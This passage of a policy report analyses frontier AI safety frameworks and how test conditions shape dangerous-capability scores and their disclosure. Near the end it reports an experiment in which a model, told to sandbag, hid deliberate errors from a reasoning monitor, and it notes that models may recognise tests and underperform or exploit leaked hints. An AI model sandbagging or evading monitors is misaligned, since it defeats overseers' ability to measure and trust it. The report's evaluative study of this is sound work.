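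The company must first establish that Opus is a safe reference model for the risk in question. Usually, this means completing the full assessment, finding the risk acceptable and sending a report to the EU's AI Office. A model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can also qualify, provided there are no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The smaller model must then meet three conditions:

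- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

If a model qualifies, the European Commission does not require independent external testing for that risk. The developer also does not have to give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of its report. Smaller models may therefore have fewer public results, which makes them harder to compare with other companies' models.

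A developer could rarely use a rival's model as the reference, because it would need detailed knowledge of that model's design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes that a developer has this knowledge of its own models, and of any other model for which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A finding that a model is "similarly safe" therefore usually compares it with another model from the same company.

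The security exemption does depend on other companies. If someone publishes the weights of a more capable model, a thief gains little by stealing the weaker one. But the exemption refers only to "inferior" capabilities and, unlike the "similarly safe" rule, does not call for benchmark scores. A model could be worse at most tasks but better at one dangerous task, and the developer would have to decide whether it counted as inferior.

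### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee any protection?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue that OpenAI's framework guarantees no particular safeguard (*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*). They examined whether its provisions demand an action or only request, encourage or allow it, and found that it requests evaluations but does not demand them. The chief executive can make a decision without the Safety Advisory Group, and the board may reverse that decision but does not have to. Coggins and colleagues also read the competitor clause as making OpenAI more tolerant of dangerous models.

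Some of their criticisms are less persuasive. They argue that by removing the "medium" level from its framework, OpenAI encourages the release of models with medium capabilities. But any scale with a threshold allows the release of models below it, and the important question is whether the threshold is in the right place. They also object that the framework is only a PDF file, which is true of every voluntary policy. The forum critique defends the competitor clause, arguing that a public promise to stay safer than the rival is better than none, although its author doesn't trust OpenAI to keep it.

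The best reply to the main criticism is that OpenAI has since acted against its short-term interests and accepted outside obligations. It gave its model the most severe label on its scale and paused valuable work. Its governance framework, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The EU code has a similar rule, and developers who follow the code must justify their decisions in a report to the AI Office.

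This is a good reply to the charge that the framework has no effect, but it doesn't show that any particular protection is guaranteed. OpenAI still decides what counts as acceptable, and the code lets each developer set its own criteria as long as it justifies them. The Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development of a Critical model depends on "a Critical standard" for safeguards, which the framework doesn't define. In August, OpenAI let Astra work continue where it met the company's new controls. Outsiders can't determine whether this was enough, because OpenAI wrote both the rule and the controls.

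A real guarantee would need a measurable requirement, such as the number of hours safeguards must withstand skilled testers' attempts to break them. It would also need someone outside the company with the power to stop a release if the safeguards failed.

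## How much does a test score depend on the way the model was tested?

The way a model is tested can determine which side of an indicative threshold it falls on. The developer chooses which version of the model to test, whether its safeguards are on, what tools it has, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. A person or a program then grades the results. Two developers could therefore get very different scores from the same model on the same questions.

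Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, elicitation includes extra training, better prompts, added tools and teams of cooperating models, and the level of effort is tied to the resources of the attackers in OpenAI's threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, gave OpenAI 75% for justifying its methods but objected that the framework doesn't specify those resources. This matters because a well-funded team with its own engineers would get different results from the same model than a novice with a chatbot would.

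### Which version of the model

A model that refuses to answer can score far below its actual ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) studied gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI offers for anyone to download. One test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20% on it. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained a version not to refuse and gave it further training in biology and web browsing, it beat the experts.

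The same approach barely changed the results in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Extra training on hacking exercises produced only a slight gain, within the margin of error. So a reader can't apply the same correction to every score from a released model.

A helpful-only version doesn't always score higher. OpenAI ran both versions of GPT-6 Astra on three of its newer biology tests. The helpful-only version did slightly better at predicting how coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 against 0.42) and how viruses that infect bacteria will mutate. But it did worse at predicting the effects of mutations on a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). These differences are small and may be partly due to chance.

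Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and a later checkpoint can be more capable than an earlier one with the same name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, including one that no model had solved before. A table that listed only "Mythos Preview" would not show this difference.

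### Safeguards and refusals

Some safeguards work outside the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. SecureBio tested Astra's biological capabilities with these classifiers off. Testing with them on would measure how much help an ordinary user could get, which is useful for judging the safeguards but not the model's capability. Scores with and without safeguards can differ greatly, as they did between the standard GPT-5.6 Sol and the permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber.

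Even without the classifiers, a model may refuse some questions, and the evaluator has to decide how to count those refusals. On OpenAI's 60-question tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 questions correctly, got 6 wrong and refused 16. The table shows its score under three rules for counting refusals.

| How refusals count | Calculation | Score | Compared with the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
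| As failures | 38 ÷ 60 | 63.3% | Below |
| Left out | 38 ÷ 44 | 86.4% | Above |
| As successes | 54 ÷ 60 | 90.0% | Above |

Whether Astra passes depends on how its refusals are scored. Counting them as failures measures how often the model answers correctly when asked directly. Counting them as successes gives OpenAI's upper bound. Leaving them out assumes that Astra would answer the refused questions correctly as often as the others, which could be wrong if it tends to refuse the harder ones.

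To reach 80%, Astra would have needed 48 correct answers, which means answering 10 of the 16 questions it refused correctly. Each question has four choices, so guessing on those 16 would have added about 4 correct answers and raised its score to 70%. To pass, Astra would have had to know some of the answers, though it could have done worse on these questions than on the ones it answered. The best way to find out whether it would have passed would be to give the 16 questions to a helpful-only version. On OpenAI's other three biology tests for the High threshold, the choice among the three rules doesn't change whether Astra reaches the mark.

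SecureBio leaves refusals out of its scores, while OpenAI counts them as successes in its adjusted scores. Astra's 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test therefore can't be compared directly with the adjusted 63.11% on OpenAI's closely related test.

The rule for counting refusals can also reverse a ranking. Suppose another model refused nothing and got 52 of the 60 tacit knowledge questions right (86.7%). It would be 23 points ahead of Astra if refusals counted as failures, but 3 points behind if they counted as successes. Real models differ this much in how often they refuse. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on dangerous biology questions and on harmless ones about similar subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at refusing the dangerous questions, but it scored only 76.3% on the harmless set, while most other leading models answered over 85% of it.

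### Tools and surrounding software

A model carries out long tasks inside a harness, also called a scaffold. This software gives the model tools, turns its output into actions, manages its memory and controls when the run ends.

The clearest measurements of the harness's effect come from general tests. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that one Claude Opus model scored 84% with its best scaffold and 56% with its worst on the same tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a smaller gap on a software engineering benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

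In cybersecurity, *CyberEvolver* (2026) tested a system that diagnoses each failed attack and rewrites its own scaffold before trying again, using up to 16 versions per target. It solved more targets than the original agent did in 16 attempts with a fixed scaffold. A test that repeats one method may therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker could achieve by changing methods.

How much a model reasons before it acts can also affect its score. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, ran the model GLM-5.1 at three levels of reasoning effort. When the model received feedback, its success rate rose from 25.0% at low effort to 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. Without feedback, the rates were 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%. High effort clearly helped, but the dip at medium effort may be chance, since it is a difference of only two successes in 60 trials.

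*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a smaller effect than some other studies. Changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) used per solved task varied up to 40-fold. A wasteful harness may therefore lower a model's score only slightly when the token budget is generous, but substantially when the evaluator caps it.

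### Token budgets

An agent uses tokens to read, reason and call tools, and most evaluators limit how many it can use. These limits have a large effect on cybersecurity scores. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, reported that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates increased by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled.

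AISI illustrates the danger with a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might solve 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points. If each doubling added the same amount, a little over 5 percentage points, the model would score about 17% at 10 million tokens. If a developer had an indicative threshold of 25%, a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would miss that the model could reach it with a larger budget. Many attackers could also afford the larger budget, since AISI's runs at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average.

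The token limit also changes estimates of how difficult the tasks a model can complete are. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts them off first. Models completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, only when they had at least 30 million tokens.

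How much a larger token budget helps depends on the domain. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this on seven benchmarks. On the hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Question-and-answer tests in biology may be more like HealthBench. Wallace and colleagues found that taking the most common answer from many copies of a model didn't improve scores on the tacit knowledge test.

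A small testing budget can also lead evaluators to underestimate models' offensive ability more than their defensive ability. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success at offensive challenges rose steadily with spending, while the strongest models came close to their best defensive performance within about 20 tool calls.

### Number of attempts

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a task at least once in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

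AISI gave GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint ten attempts each at "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 succeeded three times and Mythos Preview six. If GPT-5.5's true success rate is 30%, its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (pass@4) is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 (p = 0.3) | Mythos Preview (p = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 60% |
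| pass@4 | 76% | 97% |
| pass@10 | 97% | Over 99.9% |

Mythos Preview succeeds twice as often as GPT-5.5 when each model gets one attempt, but with ten attempts they succeed almost equally often. If one developer reported pass@4 for GPT-5.5 (76%) and another reported pass@1 for Mythos Preview (60%), GPT-5.5 would appear to be ahead even though it is the weaker model.

For a benchmark with many tasks, evaluators average pass@k across the tasks. They can't calculate this average from the overall success rate (pass@1) alone. For example, a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@4 of 50%. A model with a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt has the same pass@1, but its pass@4 is 94%.

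The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attack. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on professional-level hacking exercises. An attacker searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts in private, but making them on a live network would probably alert the defenders. Extra attempts also tend to help less and less, as *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found with an open model on hacking challenges.

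Repeated attempts also help more when a person can tell which one worked. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Resubmitting raised scores by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they were not. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit works, but a novice in a laboratory may not know for days that a step has failed. A high pass@k is therefore less informative about biological risk than about hacking risk.

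### Graders

Flawed tasks or scoring can also change a score a lot. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that such flaws can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so a true score of 20% could appear as 40%. One benchmark counted empty responses as successes. Applying the paper's checklist to CVE-Bench, one of the two tests OpenAI later retired as measures of High cyber capability, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

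OpenAI had a similar problem when it tested Astra on SEC-bench Pro, which measures how well models find flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. The public grader didn't reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI added an AI agent to review each solution, so its Astra scores are not directly comparable with those in the GPT-5.6 Sol system card.

It isn't always clear what should count as a success. In one task on ExploitBench, another benchmark, Astra received a description of a known flaw and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different known flaw and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI suspects that such recall inflated Astra's score of 100%. A real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but the result is little evidence of whether Astra could exploit a flaw it had never seen.

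A test can also give away part of the answer. In one of OpenAI's retired biology tests, the model had to find the one protein in each group of five that binds to a target, without being told that there was only one. Some checkpoints of OpenAI's models inferred this from a label in the test software containing "single_true".

### Why a score is a lower bound

OpenAI describes its evaluation results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because a genuine success shows the model can do the task, while a failure may only show that it refused, ran out of tokens or had poor tools. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives an example from CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. For both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each task was solved with at least one scaffold, but no scaffold solved them all, so testing with any single scaffold would have underestimated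 both models.

This argument holds only if the successes are genuine. Faulty graders, leaked hints and memorised answers can make a score too high. Astra's 90% on the tacit knowledge test isn't a lower bound either, because OpenAI counted refusals as successes to get an upper bound.

Two lower bounds aren't enough to rank two models. If model A scores 40% and model B scores 60%, we know only that A can solve at least 40% of the tasks and B at least 60%. If A's developer used a small budget, A might have reached 80% with a larger one. To conclude that B is better, we would need evidence that A can't exceed 60%. One way to get such evidence, which AISI is working on, is to keep raising the budget until a model stops solving harder tasks. Even then, a different scaffold might raise the score further.

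Test results can still support a ranking when models were tested with unequal effort, if the model that received less help scores higher. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training but did not do the same for rival open models, so its lead over them on some biology tests is weak evidence that it was more capable. OpenAI's o3 did not get that training either, yet it beat the specially trained gpt-oss on nearly every internal biology test. O3's lead is stronger evidence because the researchers expected most differences in the set-up to favour gpt-oss.

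Models can also recognise tests and underperform without anyone noticing, so low scores are less reliable evidence of low capability. If one model does this more than another, a comparison between them will be biased by an unknown amount, even if the evaluators test both in the same way.

### Is equal effort enough?

One way to make scores comparable is to give both models the same harness, budget and number of attempts. The scores would still be lower bounds, but any difference between them should come from the models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend matched budgets for comparing generations of models. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens for the same reason, although it acknowledges that the resulting scores understate what the models can do. Readers can make similar adjustments to developers' own results only if the developers publish their settings.

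The same set-up may suit one model better than another. For example, ARC-AGI-3, which is not a dangerous capability test, requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). A model that relied less on preserved reasoning would lose less in the standard harness, so testing both models in that harness could put Astra at a disadvantage.

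The way models are tested can also change their ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models ranked under different scaffolds. Agreement ranged from a high 0.852 on one benchmark to 0.151 on another, where changing the scaffold could substantially change which models looked best. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes a case in which adding one search tool reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5. A model may not have a single best harness, either. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 configurations and found that the best harness for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models changed from one benchmark to the next.

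The gap between models also depends on the token budget, even when every model gets the same one, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. At 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated a time horizon of about 40 minutes for one recent model and 2 hours for the leading ones. At 50 million tokens, the estimates were about 4 hours and 14 hours, which widened the gap from about 80 minutes to about 10 hours.

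Scores also depend on how evaluators divide the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the ten shorter attempts raised scores slightly on average but lowered those of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. That benchmark had only 12 problems, so the result is tentative.

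Equal settings are therefore not enough, though they are better than letting each developer choose its own. A fairer comparison would give each model the same staff time and computing power for finding its best set-up, and would report results from several harnesses and over a range of budgets. If one model led throughout, the ranking would be fairly convincing, but if the order kept changing, the test could not show which model was more capable.

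This need not be expensive, since *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* suggests that running even one alternative scaffold can reveal whether a result is fragile. In Vats and Golev's coding tests, the harness changed pass rates by no more than 8 points. A lead of 20 points in those tests would probably survive a change of harness, while a lead of 3 points could easily disappear.

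## What do developers disclose about their test conditions?

Developers disclose enough about their test conditions to explain many of their scores, but rarely enough for readers to compare those scores with another developer's. They usually describe the questions and the tools. They less consistently report the number of attempts, the token limit and the uncertainty in the result. Disclosure also varies within documents. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra explains its biology tests much more fully than its cybersecurity tests.

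### What the STREAM standard asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed checklist for these reports. It covers chemical and biological weapons benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Its eight authors include staff of SecureBio, METR and the research institute GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

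STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline for comparison, and the developer's interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A report gets one point for meeting a criterion fully and half a point for meeting only the minimum.

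For elicitation, the minimum is a list of methods, including prompts, tools and scaffolding. Full credit also requires token or time limits, sampling settings and a description of any data used for extra training. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval, and full credit requires the number of runs. A developer must also state whether it tested the released version of the model. If it did not, full credit requires an estimate of how much the two versions differ in ability.

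STREAM also asks developers to state which scores would suggest that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. The model report itself must include all this information, even if the benchmark's original paper already does.

The STREAM standard rates how well a test is reported rather than the quality of the test, so a poor test could get full marks if the developer described it thoroughly. A high score means that outsiders have the information they need to judge a result, which may still be wrong.

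### What the 2025 reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers scored most tests independently, and all three settled disagreements as a group. They invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the scores.

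At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of those fully. The reporting on individual tests met far fewer. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test, ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long written answers. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

These counts suggest that Google DeepMind disclosed the least, but they aren't a fair measure of everything the companies published. STREAM's first version excludes uplift trials and expert red-teaming, so Anthropic got no credit for its trial of bioweapon planning with Claude Opus 4, although it reported margins of error for both groups. All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, and the three reports came out before it existed.

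The three companies even reported the same test differently. Each used a form of SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test:

| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | One correct choice | All correct choices | One correct choice |
| Human expert score given | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence interval given | No | No | Yes |

The answer format matters most here. In the easier format, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format, where o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI stated in its report which format it had used, but a reader could not have known that an improvement might not show up in that format.

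Reed and colleagues had the same problem when they added human scores to Google DeepMind's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests and to be within the margin of error on the others. But the experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did, so that comparison favours Gemini.

Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria, which included providing example questions, giving full details of elicitation, and stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. For instance, Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons and steps in the "weaponization pathway". Readers can't tell from this whether the model had to recall facts or plan an attack.

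### The GPT-6 Astra card against a ten-item checklist

The table applies a shorter checklist to a newer document, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. It covers the text of the capability assessments but not the charts.

| Item | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Identifies results from the helpful-only version | Model name only | Model name only |
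| Safeguards during tests | Stated for SecureBio's tests | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tools | Stated for some tests | Stated for most tests | Stated for most tests |
| Token or time limit | Not stated | A token cap on one benchmark, without the figure | Five hours on one test |
| Number of attempts | Not stated | Stated for two benchmarks | Up to three submissions on one test |
| Treatment of refusals | Stated, with plain and adjusted scores | Not stated | Not stated |
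| Human baseline | All four tests for High | None | Best human result on one test, researchers' time on another |
| Score that would cause concern | All current tests | None | One mentioned, without the figure |
| Margin of error | None | None | None |
| Outside testers | SecureBio | Irregular | None |

OpenAI has fixed some of the problems from 2025. It now uses SecureBio's harder format for the virology test, gives the human experts' average score on it (22.1%), and explains how it derived its mark from their results. For three of its tests for the Critical biology threshold, it reports that it surveyed 14 outside experts before choosing a preliminary mark.

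However, the card's general statement on elicitation is only that OpenAI tried various methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". This statement would not get full credit under STREAM because another evaluator couldn't reproduce the set-up from it.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol makes a further improvement by listing the tests that informed each verdict separately from "additional informational assessments". *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's descriptions of several exploratory tests. In one, the model predicted which hypotheses would be supported by 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. In another, it carried out simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. The second test begins to fill the gap in OpenAI's evidence on the automation route to Critical.

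### The gaps that most limit comparison

The most important information missing from the cybersecurity results is how often the model refused. On OpenAI's test of software like that used to contain its models, GPT-5.6 Sol broke one of the 22 targets. OpenAI doesn't state how many of the other 21 Sol attempted and how many it refused. The standard version of Sol refuses most requests for advanced cybersecurity work, so refusals could have greatly affected the result. OpenAI may well have tested a version trained not to refuse, but it doesn't say whether it did.

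The number of attempts is almost as important. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench with five attempts at each flaw, and a flaw counts in full if any attempt gives the model control of the program. This score can't be compared with another developer's average over single attempts. OpenAI disclosed more about SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code. OpenAI reported results for one attempt and for four, and counted the tokens used across all four. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the problems and Sol 68.7%.

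Readers have to guess the number of attempts on the biology tests. Astra's plain score on ProtocolQA Open-Ended was 41.36%, or 44.67 of the 108 questions. Because this isn't a whole number, the score must either average several runs or include partial credit. How much the score might vary depends on which method was used.

The lack of a margin of error matters most for results close to a threshold. Astra scored 45.37% on the same test with refusals counted as successes, below the mark of 54%. If the questions are a random sample and the score comes from one run, the standard error is √(0.4537 × 0.5463 ÷ 108), or about 4.8 percentage points. The 95% range is then roughly 36% to 55%, which just includes the mark. The mark is also uncertain because it is the 80th percentile of only 19 scientists. OpenAI is probably right that Astra fell short on this test, but reporting scores to two decimal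 places makes that conclusion look more certain than it is.

A model's name can also refer to several versions. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with external classifiers off, rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of biological orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied another variant that refused every such request. A refusal rate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" would therefore mean little without the date and configuration.

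Anthropic's summary of Claude Mythos 5.1's cyber abilities compares the model with Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on tests including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which OpenAI also uses. But OpenAI ran a version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline, and it slightly changed its ExploitBench scoring between Sol and Astra. To compare the two companies' scores, a reader would need to know that Anthropic used the same ExploitGym version and ExploitBench scoring.

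OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have moved in opposite directions on disclosing which test scores would cause concern. In spring 2025, Anthropic published thresholds for individual biology tests, while OpenAI kept its own largely internal. OpenAI now publishes its thresholds for biology, while Anthropic's current policy doesn't specify which tests are decisive.

Google DeepMind's CCLs depend on expected harm, so readers need to know about its harm estimates as well as its test scores. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind said it chose its CBRN scenarios using published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It called the resulting harm estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. An outsider would therefore need more than a full list of token limits to reproduce the verdict.

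Even complete disclosure of the test settings wouldn't show whether the model performed as well as it could. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert underperformance reliably. The experiment shows that Astra can hide underperformance when told to, but it isn't evidence that Astra did so in its capability tests.

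### Which details do developers have good reason to withhold?

Developers withhold details for three main reasons. Some information could help an attacker. Published test questions could end up in training data, so that later models memorize the answers (known as contamination). Other details are trade secrets. Each reason justifies leaving out some items, but not most of the checklist.

| Reason | What it covers | What it doesn't cover |
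|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information | Attack scenarios, names of pathogens, working exploits, ways around safeguards | Number of attempts, refusal counts, margins of error |
| Contamination | Most questions and answers | Number of questions, grading method, one example question |
| Trade secrets | Custom software, exact prompts, training methods | Model version, active safeguards, human baseline |

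OpenAI has used the first reason in ways that seem justified. It keeps its three detailed scenarios for the High biology threshold private, but it has shown them to selected outsiders for comment. Its reason for not naming the software that Astra broke into will no longer apply once the makers have fixed the flaws, and OpenAI could publish more then.

Developers might be more reluctant to disclose token limits, for fear of revealing something about their costs or methods. But a round figure such as 10 million tokens would give competitors little information, and it would greatly help readers interpret cybersecurity results, because success in those tests rises steeply with the token limit.

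When details really are sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers share them with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, which would then confirm the relevant facts in the model report. They would also accept example questions with the dangerous parts blacked out. Reed and colleagues add that publishing one question carries a much lower risk of contamination than publishing the whole test.

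I think outside confirmation is a good way to show that a developer tested competently, but it is less useful for comparing developers. Two outside reviewers could each confirm that a different company had followed good practice, even if one company allowed 2 million tokens in its tests and the other allowed 50 million. To compare the results, readers would still need those numbers, or a single reviewer who had seen both companies' numbers.

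Some omissions may be due to haste. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and updated versions on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model. STREAM calls for developers to state how long they had to interpret results before release, which would help readers judge how carefully developers could have considered a surprising result. Reporting test conditions need not take long, since McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of STREAM's criteria.

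### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report when they release a new one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't specifically require token limits, numbers of attempts, refusal counts or margins of error, so a developer could probably comply and still leave most of the ten-item checklist blank.

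SB 53 allows developers to redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The description at least lets readers see that something is missing. But the rule covers only material removed from a required document, so readers get no such notice about details the developer never wrote down.

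The EU's Code of Practice calls for much more disclosure, but mainly to the regulator. Developers who follow it must tell the AI Office how they ran and scored their tests, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with any human baselines and across versions and settings. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These requirements cover several items that no company fully disclosed in 2025.

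The public version can be much less detailed. The code calls for a published summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and the summary needs only high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and safeguards. Developers may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office may therefore be able to compare two companies' test conditions in detail while outside researchers can't.

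## Can benchmarks shared by several developers serve as a common reference?

Shared benchmarks can serve as a rough common reference, but they aren't precise enough to rank the leading models. The best candidate is a virology test on which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 score within about two points of each other. When Anthropic updated its set-up for the test and reran two earlier models, their scores changed by three and four points, which is larger than that gap.

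### Which tests recur

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI developers. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), parts of the biology research benchmark LAB-Bench, and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. ProtocolQA, the test of faulty lab protocols, is part of LAB-Bench.

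Ho and Berg valued these benchmarks because results from other kinds of test are much harder to compare between companies. For example, outsiders could not tell how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial of bioweapon planning, although Ho and Berg considered it broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic both use ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built ExploitGym with collaborators from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several other institutions. Anthropic's system cards also include Cybench, an older set of hacking exercises.

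| Test | Model | Source | Variant | Score | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Refusals counted as wrong | 55.8% | OpenAI's results under the same rule |
| VCT | GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | SecureBio, in OpenAI's card | Refusals left out | 57.8% | Claude scores, roughly |
| VCT | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Updated set-up | 58% | Mythos 5 and Opus 5; Astra roughly |
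| VCT | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Updated set-up | 59% | Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5; Astra roughly |
| VCT | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Updated set-up | 55% | Mythos 5 and 5.1; Astra roughly |
| VCT | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Older set-up | 57% | Claude scores from the older set-up |
| ProtocolQA | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Open-ended answers | 41.4% | No multiple-choice score |
| Cybench | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 35 challenges, single attempts | 100% | Claude scores on the same 35 |
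| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Best results from five attempts | 100% | Not the Mythos 5.1 score |
| ExploitBench | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Share of 410 runs with a full exploit | 54% | Not the Astra score |

Only the VCT allows even a rough comparison between companies here. ExploitGym doesn't fit in the table because OpenAI reports how success rises with the number of tokens, while Anthropic counts successful exploits within two hours and within six.

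### The Virology Capabilities Test

A random guess on the VCT is right at most about 6% of the time, because a model must pick exactly the true statements from a list of four to ten. Four statements allow 16 possible selections, and ten allow 1,024.

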